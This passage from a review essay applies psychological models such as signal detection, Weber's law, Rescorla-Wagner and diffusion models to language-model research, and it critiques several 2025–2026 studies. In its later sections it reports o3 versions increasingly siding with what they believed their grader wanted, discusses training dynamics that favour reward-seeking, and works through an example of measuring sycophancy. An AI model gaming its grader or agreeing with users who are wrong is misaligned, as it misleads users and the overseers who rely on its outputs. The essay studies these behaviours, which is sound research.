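| Central quantities in physical units | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Many trials from each individual | Yes | Often | No | Yes | Often | Rarely | No |
| Mathematics borrowed from statistics or engineering | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Some models | Sometimes | No |

All five areas combine narrow, controlled tasks with formal theories. Social and personality researchers often have one without the other. The ego-depletion experiments used controlled tasks, but the theory they tested was not stated as an equation. Revelle and Condon's model of personality does have equations, but many laboratories have not tested them on a shared standard task.

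This pattern doesn't prove that the combination caused theory to accumulate. The five areas were chosen because they had succeeded, so the comparison can miss failures with the same features. Clark Hull's theory of learning is one such failure. In the 1940s, Hull stated detailed assumptions as equations and tested them in controlled experiments on rats, but later psychologists abandoned most of the system. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since researchers are more likely to write equations for an area that already has orderly findings.

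A better test would start with topics chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every topic in a psychology textbook from 1950. Researchers could record which features each topic had at the time, then check which topics later built cumulative theory.

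## What happened when these theories were applied to language models

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). None of the five theories was designed for language models, so applying them to these models helps show which of their assumptions hold only for people and animals.

Researchers have used the theories in three ways. The first is to convert a model's answers into a measurement such as d′, which is useful if it means the same thing in different conditions. The second is to describe with an equation how the answers change, for example with the amount of material to remember. The third is to make a claim about what happens inside the model to produce those answers. A theory can succeed in one of these uses and fail in another. An equation can fit behaviour that has a different cause from the one the theory proposes,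 and d′ can be a good measure for a system that contains nothing like a criterion.

### Is temperature a criterion?

Language models usually pick each token at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting called temperature. If one token scores one point higher than its only alternative, the model picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Temperature changes how often the model picks the lower-scoring token without changing the scores. This looks like what happens when an experimenter changes the payoffs in a hearing test, which moves the listener's criterion but not their sensitivity.

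Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether the comparison holds in three small open models. These were Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B, including a base version that was not trained to follow instructions. "7B" and "8B" give the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers. Cacioli treated correct answers as signals and wrong ones as noise, and measured the strength of the evidence by the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens in its answer.

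If temperature moved only the criterion, the area under the ROC curve should have stayed the same to within 0.016. It rose by between 0.071 and 0.146 from the lowest temperature to the highest, and the criterion moved as well. The analysis assumes that the stimulus stays the same, as a tone does when a listener's payoffs change. But temperature changes the model's answer, which is what the analysis classifies as signal or noise. For the base version of Llama, the area rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so the increase did not reflect greater knowledge. At higher temperatures the log-probabilities were more spread out, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

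Log-probability was also a doubtful measure of evidence, because it reflects how natural a phrase is to the model as well as whether the phrase is true. When Cacioli had the models score the official correct answers, the answers were mostly no more probable than the models' own mistakes. They were much more probable than randomly chosen wrong answers, with a sensitivity of 1.7 to 3.4, so the models had some information about what was true.

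It is also unclear whether the evidence varied more for correct or wrong answers. Slopes on z axes were below 1 in all 42 conditions, which would mean that it varied more for correct answers, as it does for studied words in human memory. But when Cacioli fitted the full unequal-variance model, the same ratio came out at 1.17 for the base version of Llama, against a slope of 0.78, which implies that the evidence varied less for correct answers. With normal distributions and enough data, the two methods should roughly agree.

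### Does a model's confidence track its accuracy?

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study metacognition, including how well people's confidence separates their right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives a ratio that equals 1 when the ratings reflect all the information available.

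The ratio requires a choice between two options, such as "old" and "new", which an open question such as "Who painted this?" does not offer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that an early version of the paper used the ratio anyway. Its numerator and denominator then came from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio was bound to be close to 1. The paper now uses the proportion of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that knowing the model's confidence removes.

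A more ordinary mistake did further damage. The program that marked the answers often missed a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and some models write longer sentences than others. Checked against human judgments, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The July 2026 revision reports results with the old and new marking:

| Model | Accuracy, old marking | Accuracy, new marking | Informativeness of confidence, old | Informativeness of confidence, new |
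|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Under the old marking, less accurate models always had more informative confidence. The new marking weakened this pattern on one set of questions and eliminated it on the other, and Cacioli withdrew the finding.

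The temperature study used the same answers from three of these models and the same kind of marking. It found that the marking program missed about 30% of correct answers but assumed that this affected all conditions equally. Its comparisons between models are therefore unreliable, while those between temperatures are safer but may exaggerate the effect of temperature at ordinary settings. In the revised analysis, the informativeness of confidence hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1 for three of the four models.

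The corrected measure seems useful for deciding when a model should decline to answer. If the base version of Llama answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, its accuracy rises from 48% to 74%. Gemma's rises from 63% to 80%, a smaller gain, as expected, since its confidence is less informative. But the evidence covers only four models, all small, and about 18% of the answers that the new marking rejects are correct.

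Signal detection theory has worked better on tasks with a real choice between two options. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Some prompts warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk.

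The warnings nearly always moved the criterion away from the risky answer. GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 with one warning and above 0.6 with the other. For an observer with a d′ of 2, a shift from −0.6 to 0.6 cuts hits from 95% to 66% and false alarms from 34% to 5%. Sensitivity changed clearly in only 4 of 27 comparisons, by 13% to 41%. Selective influence therefore mostly held, although three of the four exceptions involved GPT-5. By contrast, when Cacioli told the small models to be conservative, their criteria barely moved, their sensitivity fell, and two refused to answer 8 to 11% of the questions.

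All three of the larger models gave confidence ratings that separated their correct answers from their wrong ones fairly well, with ratios of meta-d′ to d′ between about 0.65 and 0.90. Servajean and Servajean call their approach "strictly instrumental", meaning that they use the theory to measure performance and do not claim that the models monitor themselves.

Ratings can also reflect how models use numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Three numbers made up at least 78% of each model's ratings. Gemini answered "100" on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, 21% of one model's ratings fell clearly outside it. Stevens's method had a similar problem with people, whose judgments that one sound was "six times as loud" as another could not be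 taken literally.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model had a higher ratio of meta-d′ to d′. GPT-5.2's ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95. This recommendation is less well supported than the finding about round numbers, because they calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence and correctness, an approach that Cacioli abandoned.

Measuring sensitivity and confidence separately can reveal failures that accuracy alone would hide. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had six open models complete word pairs. The user supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model generated it in others. The models later had to say where each word had come from. When Llama 3.3 70B received feedback on short lists, its sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.0 to 2.3, but it became more confident overall when it was wrong than when it was right.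 Feedback pushed the d′ of Gemma 3 12B down to −0.95. A model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of word would score about zero, so Gemma was still telling them apart but giving them the wrong labels.

### Weber's law inside and outside the model

Weber's law can describe a model's choices, and the theories that explain the law can also be claims about how a model represents numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examined both the choices and the representations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

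These models process text in 32 layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of about 4,000 values, called activations. Cacioli fed in sentences containing 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and measured the distances between the numbers' activations. If the spacing is logarithmic, 10 and 20 should be as far apart as 100 and 200. In the layers of Llama where the pattern was clearest, logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, while linear spacing explained 14 to 32%. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better for durations and lengths, in both models and all 16 later layers tested.

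The models' choices were less consistent. Cacioli asked models which of two quantities was larger when the two were in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Corrected for its preference for one answer position, Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. In a follow-up, Qwen 2.5 7B had a Weber fraction of 0.18, but the interval was too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

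Mistral's result may reflect the prompt more than its understanding of numbers. It picked the larger number only 50% of the time in one control task with ordinary digits, but both models were right more than 97% of the time in another. Both were at chance when comparing durations and lengths, despite their logarithmic spacing, but those questions mixed units such as days and years. Cacioli planned a version with a single unit but did not run it, so the models may have failed only at converting units.

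Zhou and colleagues' theory implies that a logarithmic representation leads to Weber's law only if the noise is constant, and Cacioli measured distances but not noise. The noise would also have to come from a different source than it does in people. The models always gave their most probable answer, so their errors came from differences between questions, not from variation when the same question was repeated.

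Cacioli suggests that the logarithmic spacing may come from efficient coding, because small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a number n fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. This supports the general idea but not its simplest version, in which the slope of the response is proportional to the frequency. The response would then be proportional to n^0.23, and the step from 100 to 1,000 would be 1.7 times as large as the step from 10 to 100. In the models, the two steps were almost equal. A proper test of the explanation would require training models on text with different frequencies of numbers.

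To test the mechanism, Cacioli altered the activations along the direction that best tracked a number's size. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the probability of the model's answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as altering them along a random direction. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the change was hardly larger than for a random direction. Finding an orderly representation therefore did not show that the model was using it to compare numbers. The later layers might still use it in a way this test would miss, since it altered only one direction at a time.

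### Learning rates without learning?

Researchers have mainly used the Rescorla-Wagner model to describe language models' choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose repeatedly between two planets that might contain gold. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt listed the results of all earlier rounds. In one version, each planet had gold 25% of the time, so there was no reason to prefer either.

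People in a similar experiment split their choices about evenly. In 90 to 97% of games at the lowest temperature, the language models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time. They almost always began with Planet X, the first one named, and rarely switched after finding nothing. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models still earned nearly as much as possible.

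Wang and colleagues estimated a learning rate for each game, using a version of the Rescorla-Wagner equation that updates only the chosen planet's value. A second parameter, restricted to between 0 and 5, sets how reliably the model picks the planet with the higher value. The fitted learning rates were 0.09 to 0.22 when the planets were equal and 0.17 to 0.33 when they were not. The second parameter was almost always at its upper limit of 5. They conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

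The limit on the second parameter makes these estimates hard to trust. If the equation counts gold as 1 and nothing as 0, a planet that pays off a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. With the second parameter at its limit of 5 and the other planet's value at zero, the equation predicts that the model will stay with its choice 78% of the time. DeepSeek stayed about 97% of the time after a loss. Matching that rate would require a parameter of about 14, so when the planets are equal, the fitted equation cannot produce the high rate of staying it is supposed to explain. The paper's explanation may still be right, but a simpler one may be too: the models tend to repeat their last choice. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency in future work.

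The experiment also does not test the theory's main idea, the shared error, because the equation updates only one planet's value at a time. This makes it the same as Bush and Mosteller's older rule. The models also do not learn between rounds in the usual sense, since their parameters stay fixed and they reread the whole history each time. The learning rate describes how strongly the recent lines of that history affect the next choice.

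*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rescorla-Wagner equation to prompts that mix reliable passages with false or offensive ones. When the prompt contained one piece of fake news among twenty accurate passages, the quality of GPT-4o's answers fell by 23%, and further bad passages did less harm. The paper treats V as the share of the answer that comes from each type of passage. These shares add up to 1, which is also the maximum, λ, so Rescorla and Wagner's shared error, λ − ΣV, would always be zero and the shares could never change.

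To avoid this, the adapted equation gives the other passages a different weight, γ, which makes the error (1 − γ)(1 − V). A type of passage then gains most when its share is small. That matches the diminishing harm, but so would many other curves that level off. The adaptation also drops the assumption that explained blocking. The paper also trains models to label bad passages before answering, which improved the quality of their answers by 39.8%. The result is useful, but it is not evidence for the equation, because the same training might work whatever rule the models followed.

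### Finding an item and misreading it

Research on working memory has gone furthest in testing a mechanism. Language models are convenient subjects because the whole prompt stays available to them. If a model fails to report an item, the item cannot have faded from the prompt over time.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) measured how earlier information interferes with later information in language models. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "tools: plunger" and later "tools: hammer", and asked for the latest word in each. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. Wrong answers were at first mostly earlier words from the same category, but as updates increased, they also included words that had never appeared. Telling the models to ignore old information helped little. People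 also show this interference, but in earlier experiments their performance levelled off.

Longer prompts alone did not cause the decline. In a version of the test with a fixed number of updates, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when it had to report two categories to less than 5% when it had to report all 46. But this version also changed how many answers the model had to give, so it does not isolate interference. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, while maximum prompt length made no clear difference.

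Wang and Sun conclude that models have a single limited capacity for resisting interference, much like human working memory, but their behavioural evidence does not establish this. Several kinds of difficulty produced similar accuracy curves, which different mechanisms can also produce. The curve also changed when the updates were grouped by category instead of mixed together, with accuracy staying high up to a point and then suddenly collapsing.

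*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compared two possible mechanisms using the N-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each matches the one N places earlier. After R, T, K, R in a 2-back task, the correct answer is "no", because the letter two places back is T. The final R is a lure because it matches the letter three places back. People often answer "match" to lures, and 15 language models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters did too. In the 2-back task, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of lures that matched a letter next to the correct position and to 4% of other non-matching letters. Their median d′, a measure of how well they distinguished matches from non-matches, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4.

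Models use attention to draw on earlier text, giving each earlier position a weight. Attention may be too imprecise and land on a neighbour of the right letter, or it may find the right letter while the content of other letters interferes with the decision. Either problem would produce errors on lures, so researchers cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone.

Gong found that when the models missed a true match, the most important parts of their attention system attended to the right letter in at least 84% of cases at each N from 2 to 4. The models also contained the information needed to reject lures. In the 2-back task, a simple classifier that read their activations separated matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers did little better than chance (an area under the ROC curve of 0.63).

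Gong then changed the models' activity. Sharpening their attention raised d′ by a median of only 0.05, while removing half of the information about the identities of the other letters raised it by 0.60, with gains in 42 of 43 cases. False alarms fell by at least half and hits barely changed. Removing the same amount of random information had almost no effect. In the 3-back task, the d′ of the largest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, rose from 1.60 to 3.38. The technique can only serve as a test, because the experimenter has to know in advance which letter is the right one.

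This is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than a fitted curve, and it favours interference, as some theories of human working memory do. The result does not show that people forget for the same reason. It comes from one letter task and from models that are small and old by late 2026, although removing interference helped the larger ones more. In simpler networks with a single layer of attention, which Gong trained from scratch, attention did limit performance, as the other explanation holds, and adding a second layer removed the decline.

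### Reasoning tokens as response times

The drift-diffusion model is harder to transfer because it requires response times. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so a one-word answer takes no longer when the question is hard. Reasoning models write a varying number of tokens before they answer, and that number could substitute for response time.

Almost any theory would predict that harder questions produce longer reasoning, so that result alone is not enough to support the diffusion model. The diffusion equations make a stricter prediction about caution. Suppose a language model is right 73% of the time on a set of two-choice questions, and an instruction to be careful raises this to 88%. If the instruction only widens the decision boundaries, the average number of reasoning tokens should rise to about 3.3 times its earlier value, not counting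 tokens unrelated to the decision. The diffusion model would also have to reproduce the whole distribution of reasoning lengths, for both correct answers and errors, so fitting it with the EZ method would not be a sufficient test.

The diffusion model may not suit written reasoning. It is meant for quick, single-step decisions, while written reasoning can contain many steps, including checks and changes of approach. Developers can also train a model to write less or limit how much it writes, so a short answer may reflect a restriction rather than strong evidence. An instruction to be careful may also improve the reasoning itself, which would raise the drift rate as well as the boundaries. A similar effect could explain why warnings changed GPT-5's sensitivity in Servajean and Servajean's experiment. Counting its reasoning tokens under each warning would show whether its d′ was higher when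 it reasoned for longer.

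## Which features language model research can copy

Researchers have had mixed success in applying the five theories to language models, but they can also copy the methods of the successful areas. The main features to copy are measured inputs, many trials from each subject, parameters that separate processes, tests of selective influence, agreed benchmark findings, and nested rival models. Some of these are easier to achieve with language models than with people.

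### Measured inputs and repeated trials

Experimenters can measure some properties of a language model's input exactly, such as prompt length or the number of items to remember. Gong's N-back study did this with almost no effort. The properties developers care about most, such as the difficulty of a task, are harder to measure.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach by timing experts on software and research tasks. It is expensive, because timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR has therefore had to estimate many of the longest times, as Ajeya Cotra, who works there, acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Signal detection theory requires only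 questions with known right answers, which are cheaper to use.

Repeated trials are much easier to get with language models. Gong tested each model on 1,000 sequences at each memory load. An experimenter can also return a model to exactly the same state before every trial, which is impossible with people or rats, so a blocking experiment would be simple to repeat hundreds of times on one model.

Asking a question again in exactly the same way adds nothing if the model always gives its most probable answer, because the answer will be the same each time. Experimenters have to vary the questions and the wording instead, and wording matters a great deal. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites cases where trivial changes in format altered accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In a study of moral dilemmas, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models'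 preferences. Experimenters can address this by sampling wordings, much as memory researchers sample words. Twenty wordings of each of 500 questions produce 10,000 answers, which is practical for short questions.

Ten thousand answers from one model describe only that model, and it is unclear what counts as an individual. Two copies of the same model are not two participants, but the same model with a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may behave like a different person. The closest equivalent of a second participant is probably a model trained in the same way from a different random start. Gong trained 50 of these for one experiment, but they were tiny. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors for a single model, which is too much computation to repeat 50 times. One run may also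 be a poor guide to the next. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which would make the result depend heavily on how a model behaves when reinforcement learning begins.

For now, the most practical approach is to treat each model as a separate experiment, as Smith and Little recommend for human subjects. Gong did this with 15 models from three families and reported how many showed each result.

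### Separating processes: an example with sycophancy

Parameters that separate one process from another are easy to copy, and several of the studies that applied signal detection theory already use them. They would be useful for studying sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong.

Suppose a developer shows a model 500 true and 500 false claims from users. The model agrees with 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The developer retrains it, and it then agrees with 70% and 29%. If agreeing with a true claim counts as a hit and agreeing with a false one as a false alarm, the results are:

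| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with true claims (H) | 90% | 70% |
| Agrees with false claims (F) | 60% | 29% |
| H − F | 30 points | 41 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Criterion, c | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Correct responses if half of claims are true | 65% | 70.5% |
| Correct responses if 80% of claims are true | 80% | 70% |

Retraining mainly moved the criterion. d′ has hardly changed, so the model tells true claims from false ones about as well as before, but it is less likely to agree with any claim. The developer could truthfully report that agreement with falsehoods had halved, but the model also now rejects 30% of true claims instead of 10%. If users are usually right, it makes more mistakes than before. To agree with 29% of false claims and still accept 90% of true ones, it would need a d′ of about 1.8.

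An analyst who used H − F would see it rise by 11 points and wrongly conclude that the model had become more discerning. Belief bias researchers made the same mistake for nearly 30 years.

The analysis with d′ also has weaknesses, including imprecision. With 500 claims of each kind, and new claims for the second test, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.20 to 0.30. With 10,000 of each, it would run from about −0.01 to 0.11.

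The other weakness is the assumption that the evidence for true and false claims varies equally, and testing more claims would not fix it. If the spread for false claims were 0.7 times the spread for true ones, the corrected measure d_a would fall from 1.28 to 1.06, and retraining would have made the model worse at judging claims. If it were 1.4 times as large, d_a would rise from 0.76 to 1.07. The developer cannot tell which ratio is right from one pair of rates, so they need the whole ROC curve. If the model's probabilities are available, as they were in Gong's study, the curve is easy to get. The developer can record how much more likely the model is to answer "agree" than "disagree" for each claim, then calculate H and F for many cut-offs.

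The developer should also present the same claims without saying that the user believes them. If the model agrees just as often, it is too credulous rather than sycophantic.

### Selective influence and access to internals

To check that d′ and c measure separate processes in this example, the developer could make the claims more obscure, which should lower d′, and have users say they are certain, which should change only c. If users' certainty also lowered d′, social pressure would be affecting how the model assesses claims as well as its willingness to agree. This experiment needs only a few thousand more prompts. Servajean and Servajean ran a similar one with warnings about risky answers, and selective influence mostly held.

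Instructions can change several things at once in language models, as they do in people, but experimenters can also change a model's internal activity directly. Gong disabled the ten attention components that mattered most for the N-back task, and d′ fell by a median of 0.93. Disabling ten random components from the same layers had no effect. When Gong removed the identity of the correct letter instead of the distracting ones, d′ fell by 1.54. Psychologists have no method this precise for human memory. Internal changes can still have side effects, so the random comparisons matter. The main limitation is that outside researchers can do this only with models whose parameters are public.

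Researchers also control what a model learns and in what order, so they can test how its training history affects the goals it pursues. Psychologists cannot control people's upbringing to run the same test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained artificial agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 new environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised.

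### Which findings survive a change of model?

In AI, a benchmark is usually a test that produces a score. Language model researchers have hundreds of these, but no widely accepted list of benchmark findings like the one for working memory.

A list would be hard to write because developers replace models within months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and according to Cotra, METR estimated that it could complete software tasks more than twice as long. A weakness found in one model may be gone before researchers publish. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) discusses a 2025 paper which argued that language models fail to capture basic principles of linguistic structure. One of that paper's test questions was whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the action of pleasing.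 When Futrell and Mahowald tried it on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer. This is only an anecdote, since they admit that they picked an unusually fanciful question and that single prompts are a poor way to evaluate models.

Two replications from December 2026 are more informative. In July, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 model increasingly sided with whatever they believed their grader wanted as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this training, and did not find the effect. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tested another OpenAI result, that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves behaviour more broadly. The result replicated on GPT-OSS-20B, an open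 model from OpenAI, but was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

Both results show that a finding from one model can't be assumed to hold for language models in general. Neither shows that the original finding was wrong, because the models differ in size, training data and other ways. Gong's result is a better candidate for a benchmark finding, since interference limited performance in all three families and across a 200-fold range of sizes. However, disabling the ten most important attention components lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest models but by only 0.21 in the largest, which spread the task over more components. A theory of this limit should therefore refer to interference rather than to particular components. All of Gong's models are old as of late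 2026, so the result still needs testing on newer ones.

Researchers could learn how long findings last by choosing fifty published experiments and rerunning them whenever a major model comes out. This would cost far less than repeating fifty experiments on people, because the prompts and scoring programs already exist.

Language model researchers would need new test items each time they run a test. Lin points out that questions from a standard personality test appear word for word on the web, so a model may have learned the usual answers in training. Formal theories make new items easier to produce because they specify which features of a task matter. For example, anyone can generate new random letters for an N-back task, but a new moral dilemma may differ from the old one in unintended ways.

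### Do time horizons, scaling laws and training dynamics explain anything?

Researchers already describe language models with several equations, some of which could become cumulative theories. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, offers a useful standard for judging them. An explanation must specify what it explains, and the evidence must rule out weaker alternatives that would predict the same behaviour. Wang proposed this standard for language models as accounts of human decisions, but it applies equally well to theories of language models.

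METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Researchers read it off a psychometric function:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where P is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the equation of item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds at 92% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks. The 50% cut-off is a convention, like the one for just-noticeable differences. With a cut-off of 80%, the same model's horizon would be 3.2 hours.

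*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that it needed these tasks because people could do most of the original ones in 8 hours or less, and with so few long tasks the estimates had become very imprecise. For example, Cotra gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

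The time horizon describes progress but doesn't explain it. Cotra calculated that the trend up to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Models passed that by November, and the trend could not have shown why progress would speed up.

The units are also less regular than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a model that allows a curved relation between human time and difficulty for AI. METR's straight line is a special case of this model, so the field already has an example of nested rival models. The more general model better predicted data not used to fit it. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes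 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Fechner assumed that just-noticeable differences were equal steps in sensation, and measuring AI capability raises a similar problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, so claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on the measure chosen. A doubling time of 3.6 months describes growth in hours of human work, not necessarily in ability.

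An explanation would need a reason why longer tasks are harder. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. The model's success rate would then halve each time the task got one horizon longer, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 96% of one-hour tasks but only 6% of 64-hour tasks. This account has no β to adjust, so it is easier to refute. Fithian's flat region counts against it, at least for short tasks. Under Ord's account, a model with an 8-minute horizon should complete 84% of 2-minute tasks and 7% of 30-minute tasks, a far larger drop than a nearly flat curve allows.

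The time a task takes people also cannot be the only source of difficulty. METR's new tests included some that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

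Scaling laws are more precise. They relate a model's error in predicting text to its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D, often as

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as much of the error that is due to limited size. This says much more than Reflection's statement that its model's capabilities kept improving with more reinforcement learning, which gives only a direction. But the equation is still a statistical model, like the power function that psychologists often fit to forgetting, and it doesn't explain why the error follows a power law.

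In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for the scaling law. In their model, predicting text takes many separate skills, the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.3, and language models learn common skills before rare ones. After a language model learns n skills, its remaining error is the total frequency of the skills it hasn't learned, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.3. The scaling law follows if the number of skills a language model can learn is proportional to its size. Like Georgiou's model of forgetting, this explains a curve by deriving it from assumptions about a process. But researchers have to measure how often each skill is needed without using the error curve, or the argument is circular. The efficient-coding account of Weber's law has the same requirement.

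The newest candidate concerns reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common as a model attempts tasks. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits spread during this training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures responsible, and they tested it on several kinds of training.

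As a much simpler example, suppose that responses with a certain trait earn more reward, so each round of training multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.5. A trait that starts in 1% of responses will appear in 37% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. If it starts in 0.01%, it will reach only 25% after twenty rounds, so the result depends on the trait's starting frequency as well as the reward.

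The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. For example, if a developer divides 1,000 training updates evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 updates. With 100 environments, it gets 10. A strategy that works in every environment can benefit from all 1,000 updates in both cases.

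This framework comes closer to an explanation than time horizons do, because it identifies a cause that researchers can change on its own. However, a decomposition can be true by definition, just as a shop's revenue always equals its average price times the number of items sold. Researchers should therefore judge the framework by whether measurements from some training runs predict what happens in others. Van der Weij and colleagues published only in early December 2026, so outside researchers have hardly begun to check this. An obvious test is whether the framework, given measured pressures, predicts that reward-seeking would grow in o3 but not in Olmo 3.

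Other work on reinforcement learning has either a derivation or broad evidence, but not both. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives the prediction that agents will progress from simple, low-reward strategies to complex, higher-reward ones, but confirms it only in a small grid world. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen reports that the main changes to a model's parameters follow a straight line during training. Extrapolating from an early stretch made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This held for 13 models and 10 training methods, which makes it a good candidate for a benchmark finding, though it still needs an explanation.

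### Does the field already accumulate?

Linguists have argued about whether language model research is cumulative. Futrell and Mahowald argued for using language models to study language. Rawski and Heinz objected that this would turn linguistics into a niche within psychology, and quoted Meehl's complaint that theories in psychology come and go out of "baffled boredom". Futrell and Mahowald called this a "sneering dismissal" of psychology and replied that experiments on language models have a "strong cumulative character".

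Futrell and Mahowald's example is research on filler-gap dependencies. In "I know what the guest ate at dinner", "what" is a filler for the gap after "ate". A model that has learned this should give a low probability to "the soup" in "I know what the guest ate the soup at dinner", because those words occupy the gap. Researchers can measure this directly from the model's word probabilities. Futrell and Mahowald cite seven papers from 2018 to 2025 and say that early results led to challenges and refinements, and that later work built on earlier methods and data.

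Research on how language models handle fillers and gaps is cumulative, but much of its theory comes from linguists, who had worked out the rules for human languages before anyone tested a language model on them. Those rules specify which sentences a model should assign low probability, but not how low or after how much training. The research itself has mostly accumulated findings and methods, as working memory research has.

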